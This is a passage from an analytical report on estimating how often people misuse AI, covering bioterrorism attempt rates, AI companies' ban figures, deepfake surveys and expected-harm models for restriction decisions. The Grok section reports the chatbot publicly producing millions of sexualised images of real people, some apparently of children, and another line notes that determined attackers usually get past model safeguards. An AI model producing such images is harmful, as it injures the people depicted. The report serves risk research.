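As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has deliberately started an epidemic. The rate could still be above zero, but this record limits how high it could be. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per person-year, the chance of no events in *n* person-years is e^(−λ*n*). That chance is 5 per cent when λ*n* is about 3, and lower at higher rates, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence.

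If none of the 20 million graduates had made an attempt in 30 years, or 600 million person-years, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 ÷ 600 million, or 0.005 per million. This would rule out Righetti's rate of 0.03. The 150,000 biologists make up only 4.5 million person-years in the same period, so with no attempts their upper bound would be about 0.7 per million, and Righetti's 0.3 would still be possible. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about biologists, the group whose rate matters most today, because there are so few of them.

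An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 per cent bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Bayesian statisticians combine the data with a prior, which is a starting assumption about the rate. With two common priors meant to favour no particular answer, the average estimate after zero events is 1/*n* or half of that, so the bound is three or six times as high. Multiplying several bounds together compounds the exaggeration. The paper recommends using a prior that includes what is already known, such as the rates of comparable events, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

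### Hidden plots and waves of imitation

The 3/*n* bound assumes that someone would have recorded any attempt. Righetti notes that terrorism databases can omit plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned, and that American state and local police don't have to report them nationally. The poison ricin shows how big the gap might be. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts felt strongly that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year, at least 30 times as many. If only one attempt in 30 is recorded, the upper bound for graduates rises from 0.005 to 0.15 per million, and Righetti's 0.03 is possible again. However, the experts based their ricin figure on impressions rather than a count.

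The bound also assumes a constant rate, but rates of violence change. With about 14,000 murders a year, chance alone would rarely change the total by more than 3 or 4 per cent between years, but murders fell by 18 per cent in 2025. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no link to any group committed half of them. Righetti cites evidence that news coverage can inspire imitators of public shootings. Covid-19, though, doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Attempts at epidemic terrorism are too rare to test whether they cluster. With 13 cases in three decades, even a doubling of the rate halfway through could easily go unnoticed.

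If attempts come in waves, a quiet period is less reassuring. Suppose each decade has a one-in-three chance of a wave, and attempts happen only in waves. There is then about a 30 per cent chance of three quiet decades in a row (two thirds cubed), however many attempts each wave brings. An analyst using the 3/*n* rule would treat those 30 years as strong evidence of a low rate, and might badly underestimate the number of attempts in the next ten.

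### Does capability create intent?

Some experts expect that more people will attempt mass harm once it becomes easier. Righetti compares someone who thinks a biological weapon would take a year and have a 1 per cent chance of working with someone who thinks it would take three months and have a 20 per cent chance. The second person expects a chance of success per month of work that is 80 times as high, so they have a much stronger reason to start. For a future in which AI can coach novices through such a project, Righetti doubles the attempt rates for graduates and other people, but not for biologists. The doubling is a judgement, and no data rule out an increase of only 10 per cent or a tenfold increase.

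Sceptics reply that people rarely use the destructive means they already have. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than the highest possible death toll, and an epidemic could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State told their scientists to work on weapons that don't spread from person to person. The Michigan survey also gives the sceptics some support. Gun owners were no more likely than other people to have thought of shooting someone, which suggests that owning a weapon doesn't create the wish to use it. But people who buy guns may differ from others in ways that hide an effect, and the comparison doesn't show whether owners are more likely to act on the thought. The wish can also come before the means, since among people without a gun who had thought of shooting someone, 21 per cent had considered getting one to do it.

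Cheap lasers are a good test of what happens when almost anyone can endanger strangers. Figures from the FAA, America's aviation regulator, show that pilots' reports of people shining lasers at aircraft rose from 5,663 in 2018 to 13,304 in 2023. The FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) gives 10,994 for 2025. That is about 32 reports per million Americans, not far below the murder rate of 41 per million. People do this even though it is a federal crime and civil fines alone can reach $11,000 per violation, according to AVweb's *U.S. Laser Strikes Decline For Second Year*. The rate among laser owners must be much higher. If one American in 20 owned a laser, it would be about 640 per million owners.

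These are counts of reports, so they miss strikes that no pilot noticed and may include the same person several times. They also don't record motives, and someone may point a laser at a plane out of curiosity, without realising that it can blind the pilot. Pilots have reported nearly 90,000 strikes since 2016, but AVweb reports only 337 related injuries since 2010, so fewer than one reported strike in 250 injured anybody. The laser figures support the view that people will use a harmful tool when it is cheap, quick and works from a distance, but they are weak evidence of how many would use one to kill. Product tampering and false emergency calls would be useful further tests, because nearly everyone already has the means, so the rates can be calculated over the whole population.

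Airline pilots are a more relevant case because a pilot can kill hundreds of people within minutes, without months of preparation or new skills. Six did so, or tried to, between 1970 and 2024, a rate of 0.3 per million pilots a year. That rate is tiny, but it is 20 times the rate of public mass shootings among American adults and more than 100 times the rate of plots against presidents.

Part of that difference may be unrelated to access. These pilots were suicidal, and some may have cared little about the passengers. But airlines screen their pilots, which should lower the rate, and expecting to die in the crash deters people who want to live. Still, if AI reduced months of difficult work to an afternoon, past terrorist plots would be the wrong reference class, because most of the people who now give up partway would no longer need to persevere. The pilots' rate would then be a more sensible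 starting point than 0.01, even if nobody's motives had changed.

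## Misuse rates observed among users of AI

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, so they could count malicious users directly instead of inferring the number from questionnaires and past attacks. Anthropic's enforcement pages give the number of banned accounts, whatever the reason for the ban, but not the number of malicious users or the total number of users.

### Banned accounts

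Anthropic has published the number of bans for each half-year since July 2024. The figures below come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the pages that replaced it, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Rules that count |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
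| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The number of banned accounts rose almost eightfold in the last half-year, but the number of people who wanted to do harm may not have risen as much. Anthropic may have gained users, improved its detection or caught someone who registered accounts in bulk. Since the Anthropic update of January 2026, the count has also included people whose only offence is using its Claude models from a country where the company doesn't offer them, so a student there who wants help with an essay counts the same as a fraudster. The page doesn't break down the bans by offence or give the total number of users, so outsiders can't calculate a rate of malicious use from them.

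Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 banned users appealed and 42,000 (about 11 per cent) won. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would be errors. The real number is probably lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. In late 2024 only 4 per cent of appeals succeeded, so the mass bans of 2026 may have been less accurate than earlier bans.

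Anthropic's figures on child abuse are narrower and easier to interpret. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. In 12,614 of these reports, a file matched an abuse image already known to investigators, which seldom happens by accident. But one person can be the subject of several reports. A match also shows only that someone uploaded an illegal image, not that Claude helped them do anything.

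### Hacking, fraud and covert campaigns

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe particular offenders. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) covers cases from March 2025 to March 2026. Of the 832 accounts, 67 per cent had used AI to write malicious software and 6.5 per cent to move deeper into networks they had already broken into. Both figures are shares of accounts that Anthropic had already banned for hacking, so they don't show how common these activities are among all users. Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts in 2025 alone, about 2,600 times as many. Serious hacking may be that rare, or the company may only have time to investigate a small number of cases.

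Threat reports are better evidence of how much harm each offender does. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, tries to assess how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and that it saw millions of scam-detection interactions a month (*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). If "millions" means at least two million, then about 670,000 or more interactions a month helped someone run a scam. These figures don't show how many people were responsible, which could be several hundred busy gangs or several hundred thousand individuals.

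A few organised users can also do more damage than many casual ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two groups of accounts the company had banned, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the organisation's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and that the operatives used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the group's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

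OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet two groups of accounts would barely affect a total like Anthropic's 11.4 million. They would also be hard to find by searching for propaganda. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, which would look much like ordinary office work.

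A count of malicious users can record a large operation as a single case. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the person also had it edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred a large and sustained state effort to suppress dissent.

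### Adults who make sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or having sex. Sexual deepfakes are the best available test of what people do when a harm becomes easy to inflict. Anyone with a phone and a photograph of the victim can make one in minutes, and researchers can ask the general public about them instead of relying on company records.

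*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Overall, 1.8 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 2.2) said that since turning 18 they had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of someone without that person's consent. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent in Belgium to 2.6 per cent in the United States. About 1 per cent reported making such a video, 1 per cent threatening someone with one, and 0.7 per cent sharing one.

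These are shares of people who have ever done it, so they must be converted to yearly rates before being compared with yearly crime rates. Consumer deepfakes first appeared in late 2017, so respondents had about five and a half years in which to do it. If first offences were spread evenly over that period, 1.8 per cent would mean roughly 3,300 new offenders per million adults a year, about 80 times the American murder rate. Careless answers could explain a good part of so small a percentage, but even a quarter of it would be 20 times the murder rate.

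A later survey by Umbach and others found a higher rate. Of 7,231 adults, 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*). The rate was 6.1 per cent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 per cent in Australia and 2.6 per cent in the United States. The overall figure is below the simple average of the three, about 4 per cent, evidently because it gives more weight to the larger population of the United States.

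The American rate was 2.6 per cent in both surveys, even though the tools had become much easier to use and the later survey counted photographs as well as videos. This is some evidence that easier tools don't always create many more offenders, but it is fairly weak because the surveys used different panels and questions, and samples of this size could miss a rise of about one percentage point.

Most of these people didn't describe themselves as malicious. Those who made deepfakes most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and those who shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. But 22 per cent of makers and 26 per cent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the victim's reputation. If about a quarter of all offenders had that aim, they would be 0.8 per cent of adults, or 8,000 per million. Going by the D16 data, there are about 20 people who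 would like to make someone suffer for each of these offenders, and about 4,000 for each murder committed in a year. Far more of the people who wish harm act on it when the act is easy and the risk of punishment seems low.

People abused intimate images long before deepfakes existed, so AI doesn't cause all of this harm. *Sextortion*, which also covers 16,693 people in ten countries, found that 4.8 per cent had threatened to share intimate images of any kind, nearly five times the share who had made such threats with a deepfake video. Some people who use deepfakes would otherwise have used real photographs, so AI adds less risk than the number of deepfakes suggests. But deepfakes can also be made of people who have never taken or sent an intimate picture.

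### Surveys of minors

Surveys of teenagers disagree so much that they can't all be right. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), from the American child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Two per cent, or 24 people, said they had made deepfake nudes of someone else, for reasons including curiosity, dares and revenge for bullying. The rate among those under 18 was 1 per cent. Six per cent of all respondents said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

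About three months later, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) asked 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 similar questions. Thirty-six per cent said someone had made such an image of them without their consent, six times Thorn's rate. Fifty-five per cent had used a "nudification" tool, which shows what a clothed person might look like naked. That figure mainly reflects teenagers making images of themselves, so it is not a misuse rate.

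Steel's sample has serious problems. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, and they had been able to read the questions first. Of the 936 teenagers who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the target range, although the panel company had chosen them from demographic details it already held. If the company was wrong about more than a quarter of them, it was probably also wrong about some of those who passed the age check. Thorn's rates are more believable, but teenagers may well hide what they have done, especially as their parents had to approve their participation.

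More teenagers report this behaviour among their peers than admit to it. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* (2025) mentions an earlier survey in which 11 per cent of 1,040 minors reported that peers had used AI to make nudes of other children. That figure is compatible with 1 per cent of teenagers doing so, if each teenager would hear about it when any of 12 acquaintances did it (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent).

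### Grok's sexualised images

In the winter of 2025–26, the popular chatbot Grok briefly made sexual deepfakes almost effortless to create. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in threads on the social network X, and in December it gained the ability to edit their pictures. Users could ask it to undress someone in a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread.

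The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 12,995, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. From this the group estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made were sexualised, over a period that the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives as 29 December to 9 January. About 23,000 of the 4.6 million probably showed children, but that estimate rests on 101 pictures in the sample. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, give a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million images of women.

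On 5 and 6 January, Grok was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to a researcher cited in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Giving a social network's whole audience a free tool clearly increased the number of images, but these figures don't show how many people made them. Three million images could come from a million people who made three each, or from 30,000 who made a hundred each.

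*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) counted people, using about 2 million public conversations with Grok collected between 19 February and 27 March 2026. An AI model searched the conversations in which Grok had made an image, looking for cases where a user had asked for and received an intimate image of a real person. A human reviewer then checked every case the model flagged.

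| Unit | Cases | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images, 29 December–9 January | 12,995 | 20,000 sampled images | 65% |
| Conversations, 19 February–27 March | 1,526 | 50,041 conversations with an image | 3.05% |
| The same conversations | 1,526 | 2,039,067 conversations of all kinds | 0.07% |
| Users, 19 February–27 March | 839 | 19,998 users who asked for an image | 4.2% |

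The most useful of these figures for deciding who should have an image editor is the 4.2 per cent of users who used it to get an intimate image of a real person within about five weeks. In 57 of the conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Leaving these out lowers the share of image conversations only to 2.94 per cent.

In January X had limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers and introduced measures to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The fall from 65 to 3 per cent doesn't measure how well these restrictions worked, because the two studies also used different definitions, and the first counted any sexualised image. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate went up or down. Their 4.2 per cent is a rate among users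 who mostly had to pay for a tool that was meant to block revealing edits of real people.

### Biases in platform data

The rate of flagged conversations includes false alarms, which matter most when the harm is rare. In the Grok study, the AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and the reviewer rejected 1,117 of them. These false alarms made up about 2.3 per cent of innocent conversations. If real cases had been a hundred times rarer, there would have been only 15, and nearly 99 per cent of the flags would have been wrong. If a company reported the share of conversations its software had flagged for weapons, with no human review, most of those flags would be false alarms.

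Curious people and researchers also inflate the misuse figures. Someone who asks how a poisoning worked may be writing a novel, studying toxicology or testing the model's safeguards. Experimenting is a common motive even among people who do abuse a tool, according to the deepfake surveys. This inflates counts of dangerous questions more than counts of dangerous acts, since a person who posts a fake nude of a classmate has done harm whatever their reason.

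Stricter enforcement can by itself raise the number of banned accounts if offenders register again after each ban. Repeat offenders also inflate counts of requests. In the Grok study, 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine people accounted for 20 per cent, an average of about 34 cases each. Without those nine, there would have been a fifth fewer cases, but the share of users who offended would still have been 4.2 per cent.

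Other biases lead to undercounts of offenders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only part of a scheme, and that part may look harmless. Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so they missed anyone whose requests it refused. They also saw only a sample of each person's public requests and none of the private ones.

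Being watched may deter people as well. The requests to Grok were public and came from accounts that X could identify, yet 4.2 per cent of the users still made them. Many of those people probably expected no punishment, whereas someone planning a murder has much more reason to worry that a company will read the conversation and call the police. A low rate of requests for help with murder on a monitored service is therefore poor evidence of how people would behave with a model that runs privately on their own computer.

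Determined users can already move to downloadable models. Fontana and colleagues cite Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, who found that public model-sharing sites host many models for making deepfakes of real people. They also cite Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American law did not reduce activity on three forums where people make such images. When a persistent offender leaves ChatGPT or Claude for a downloaded model, the observed misuse rate falls without any reduction in harm.

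Observed rates of casual abuse could be too high or too low. Confirmed cases probably undercount serious, planned crimes, because the people who commit them have the most reason to hide or go elsewhere.

### Ranges for each kind of harm

| Harm | Population and period | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|
| Making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes | Adults in the surveyed countries, since age 18 | 1–4% |
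| Doing so to destroy someone's reputation | The same adults | 0.2–1% |
| Obtaining an intimate image of a real person from Grok | Users who publicly asked for an image, over five weeks | About 4% |
| Making deepfake nudes of other people | Americans aged 13–17, ever | About 1%, with no reliable upper limit |
| Fraud, hacking and influence campaigns | Users of AI chatbots | None |
| Violence and weapons | Users of AI chatbots | None |

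The lower end of the first range allows for some careless answers, and the upper end allows for some concealment. Individual countries can fall outside this range. The second range is about a quarter of the first, based on the motives people gave. For these harms, evidence of conduct is a better guide than personality scores because it includes everyone who acted, whatever their motive.

The companies report how many cases of fraud and hacking they found, but not how many users they had. If Anthropic had 10 million active accounts, the 832 hacking cases would be 83 per million, and if it had 100 million they would be about 8. A rate per user means little for influence campaigns, because they have few operators and each one does a lot of harm. It makes more sense to count the campaigns and estimate how far each one spread.

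For violence and weapons, Righetti's attempt rates, derived from comparable events, are still the better starting point, but company records could improve on them. Suppose a company with a billion users found no one seriously trying to build a biological weapon in a year. If its checks would catch every such person, the rate would be below 0.003 per million by the 3/*n* rule, well under Righetti's 0.01 for people without scientific training. If they would catch only one in a hundred, the upper limit would be 0.3 per million, which rules out very little. A company could estimate its detection rate by having testers pose as attackers, although real attackers may be harder to catch.

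## Calculating expected misuse from a per-person rate

To turn an attempt rate into a yearly forecast of harm, an analyst multiplies it by three other quantities:

expected added harm = people with access × attempt rate × added chance of success × harm per success

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI model has 100 million users, and each year one in 100,000 of them tries to hack a company and extort money from it. That makes 1,000 attempts a year. If the model raises the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, 50 more attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the added harm is $100 million a year.

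Analysts in other industries have long calculated risk in much the same way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI. They split the number of attempts into the number of people who try and the number of attempts each person makes, because AI could both attract new offenders and let existing ones work faster. They estimate every factor with and without AI, and the difference between the two results is the marginal risk.

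This longer calculation gives a different answer when a model also makes people try more often. If the 1,000 attempts doubled to 2,000, the number of successes would rise from 50 to 200, an increase of 150. The short formula, which uses the original attempt rate, gives an increase of only 50.

Some harms would be intolerable even once, and for these the chance of at least one event is often more useful than the average number. If events happen independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−λ). A λ of 0.01 gives a chance of 1 per cent, 0.1 gives about 10 per cent, 1 gives 63 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. (The 3/*n* rule for harms with no recorded events is this last case in reverse.)

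### Three harms in one population

The next table adds two more invented harms to the extortion example, again with 100 million users.

| | Small fraud | Extortion | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected attempts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Added chance of success | 10 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Expected added successes | 100,000 | 50 | 0.01 |
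| Harm per success | $500 | $2 million | $100 billion |
| Expected added harm | $50 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Small fraud is a million times as common as the mass-casualty attack but does a twentieth of the expected harm. This ranking depends on the assumed harm from a successful attack, here $100 billion (10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each). If a successful attack did $1 billion of harm, its expected harm would be $10 million, and it would rank last. The attack ranks above extortion only if a success does more than $10 billion of harm.

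The $1 billion is also an average, and the loss in any actual year would be far from it. There is a 63 per cent chance that somebody attempts the attack in a given year, but only about a 1 per cent chance that an attack succeeds because of the model. In about 99 years out of 100 the model adds nothing to this kind of harm, while the fraud losses recur every year. A company that judged the danger by its first few years would probably conclude that fraud was the bigger problem.

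Small yearly chances accumulate, however. In the essay excerpted by Axios, Dario Amodei doubts that biological attacks will follow as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries about the risk added up over millions of people and a few years. Over five years in the invented example, the chance of at least one attempt is over 99 per cent, and the chance of an added success is about 5 per cent.

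Frequent crimes can cause more total harm than rare ones. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For theft of login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They calculate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Low-skill crimes such as phishing account for 73 per cent of the increase.

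That percentage is largely an assumption, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. Adding these figures can also count some harm twice, since a thief may sell a stolen password to a gang that then extorts the same company.

### Sotos's model of survival

Some harms can happen only once. The physicist Enrico Fermi wondered why we see no sign of alien civilisations when the universe has room for so many. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any species able to build rockets soon learns to engineer its own biology, and then dies out when a single individual designs a disease that kills everyone.

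Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this idea into arithmetic. Suppose that *E* people are able to destroy civilisation and that each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does it in a year is (1 − *P*)^*E*, which is very close to exp(−*EP*) when *P* is small. The chance of surviving *t* years is then exp(−*EPt*). It falls to one half when *EPt* is about 0.7, so:

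median survival ≈ 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*)

If 180,000 people have the ability, median survival is about 3,900 years when *P* is one in a billion and about 4 years when *P* is one in a million. A median of 100 years would require a *P* of about one in 26 million. Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of medical research, to help estimate how many people have the ability, and put median survival at decades to centuries even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology. The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median period, so after 80 periods about one in 10^24 would be left. Sotos suggests that this could explain why we haven't detected other civilisations.

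When one person can do unlimited damage, the number of people with access matters a great deal. In the model, if AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, a *P* of one in a billion would mean a median of 7 years instead of 3,900.

But *P* is much smaller than an attempt rate, because it also includes the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that a success destroys civilisation. Righetti's estimate for biologists with laboratory doctorates was 0.3 attempts per million a year. At that rate, 180,000 people would make one attempt about every 18 years. If every attempt ended civilisation, median survival would be about 13 years. If only one in a thousand did, it would be about 13,000 years. Nobody has data on the chance that a successful attempt would destroy civilisation, so the model is better for showing how the factors combine than for predicting a date.

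### Differences between people and uncertainty about everyone

The formula uses the same *P* for everyone. Sotos says that a distribution of values would shorten survival. This is true when the values differ between independent people, although the effect is usually tiny.

Suppose that 180,000 people each have a *P* of one in a million. The chance of getting through a year is then 83.5 per cent. If all the danger instead comes from 18 of them, each with a *P* of 1 per cent, the average is unchanged, the chance of getting through the year is about the same, and median survival falls by only about a week. Even if the whole risk came from one person with a *P* of 18 per cent, the median would fall only from 3.9 to 3.5 years. An analyst who knows the average rate can therefore ignore the spread when estimating survival, though the police would find it much easier to watch 18 people than 180,000.

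Uncertainty that applies to everybody at once has the opposite effect. Suppose *P* is the same for all 180,000 people, and it seems equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The average is about one in 2 million.

| | Using the average *P* | Keeping both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in the first year | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Median survival | 8 years | 29 years |
| Mean survival | 11 years | 2,800 years |

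The mean rises so much because civilisation would last about 5,600 years on average if the lower value were right. Sotos's remark is therefore wrong for this kind of uncertainty. Replacing an uncertain rate with its average has little effect on a forecast for next year, but it can make a forecast for the next century badly wrong.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the problem with a coin toss that decides whether the universe contains many alien civilisations or none. The average number is large, but seeing none would not be surprising, because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

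Attempts at rare crimes work the same way. If an analyst knows that λ is exactly 1, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 63 per cent. If instead there is a 90 per cent chance that λ is 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 9.1, the expected number of attempts is still 1, but the chance of at least one drops to 19 per cent. The expected harm is the same in both cases, as long as each attempt does the same damage.

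### Skill and malice

Multiplying an average attempt rate by an average chance of success gives the right answer only if the people who try are about as skilled as everyone else. They may not be, since people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the deep expertise it requires, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the risk from hacking often comes from a fairly small number of highly capable attackers, who can find, adapt or build the tools they need.

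In a hypothetical case, one user in a hundred is skilled, and the users together make 100 attempts a year. A model raises a skilled person's chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent and an unskilled person's from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent.

| Who makes the 100 attempts | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unskilled people | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 1 skilled and 99 unskilled people | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
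| Only skilled people | 20 | 25 | 5 |

A wrong guess about who the attackers are could change the number of successes without the model by a factor of 200, but it changes the number the model adds by a factor of only 2.5. Marginal risk is less sensitive to the link between skill and malice because the model raises both groups' success rates by a similar number of percentage points. If the model helped only novices, the last row would show no added successes, and the link would matter a great deal.

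There is little evidence on which group gains more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model to simulate cybersecurity experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

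Skilled attackers may also choose bigger targets, so harm per success can rise with skill. The safest approach is to calculate expected harm separately for each group, using its own attempt rate, chance of success and harm per success, and then add the results.

### Groups, repeated attempts and defence

A per-person rate can mislead when people work together. If 1,000 people each attempt a crime alone with a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10. If the same people form 200 groups of five, and each group has a 10 per cent chance, the expected number doubles to 20 despite there being fewer attempts. AI might do the work of the other four members of a group. If it gave each of the 1,000 people, acting alone, a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number would be 100.

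People can also try again. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Attempts often aren't independent, because a defence that stops the first will probably stop the next 99 as well, and each attempt gives the police another chance to catch the offender.

For crimes that software can carry out, the number of offenders may eventually matter less than the number of attempts they can make. Anterola and colleagues note that if AI systems attack on their own at machine speed, the volume of attacks could depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people are involved. In the nine cyber scenarios, though, a rise in attempts per attacker was never the biggest cause of added harm. The AI-generated explanations included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as limits.

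Higher chances of success may attract more people as well, a link that Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out of their methodology.

Defences reduce expected misuse at two stages. First, a company can stop some offenders from getting dangerous help, so "people with access" should mean people who can actually get that help. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the cyber results by the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still usually get past the safeguards of recent models.

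Potential victims can also use AI to defend themselves. Anterola and colleagues set this effect to zero in their main calculation and then tested other values. If AI defences cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill crimes, the total would fall from $68 billion to $43 billion a year. If they cancelled three quarters, it would fall to $31 billion. Cancelling all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more skilled attackers.

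The same reasoning applies to *P* in Sotos's model. If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise end civilisation, median survival would be a hundred times as long. For a starting *P* of one in a million, it would rise from 4 years to nearly 400.

### When a tenfold error matters

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an attempt rate that is ten times too high makes the expected harm ten times too high. Whether this changes a decision depends on what the company would give up to prevent the harm. Suppose a restriction on the model would prevent all the added harm of one kind but would burden legitimate users. Restricting help with persuasive messages would inconvenience a great many people, whereas few need help with weapons. The burdens below are again invented, and the harms come from the three-harm example.

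| Harm | Attempt rate ten times lower | As estimated | Ten times higher | Cost of restriction | Worth restricting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million | $1 billion | No, at any of the three rates |
| Extortion | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $200 million | Only at the highest rate |
| Mass-casualty attack | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes, at all three rates |

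A tenfold error matters only for extortion. The quickest way to check is to work out the attempt rate at which the harm would equal the cost:

break-even rate = cost of restriction ÷ (people with access × added chance of success × harm per success)

For small fraud this is one user in five, 20 times the estimated rate. For the mass-casualty attack it is one in 2 billion, a twentieth of the estimated rate. For extortion it is one in 50,000, only twice the estimated rate, so further research on how many people attempt extortion could change the decision. Money for similar research on the other two harms would be better spent on something else.

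In the cybercrime calculation, for example, the 90 per cent interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime without AI runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with that cost, so for a model open to the public it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues use a reference level of $1 billion, and this whole range is above it. When only vetted users have access, the added harm is below $1 billion at the low and middle estimates but could be above it near the top. A tenfold range in the attempt rate would have the same effect, because the calculation also multiplies by that rate.

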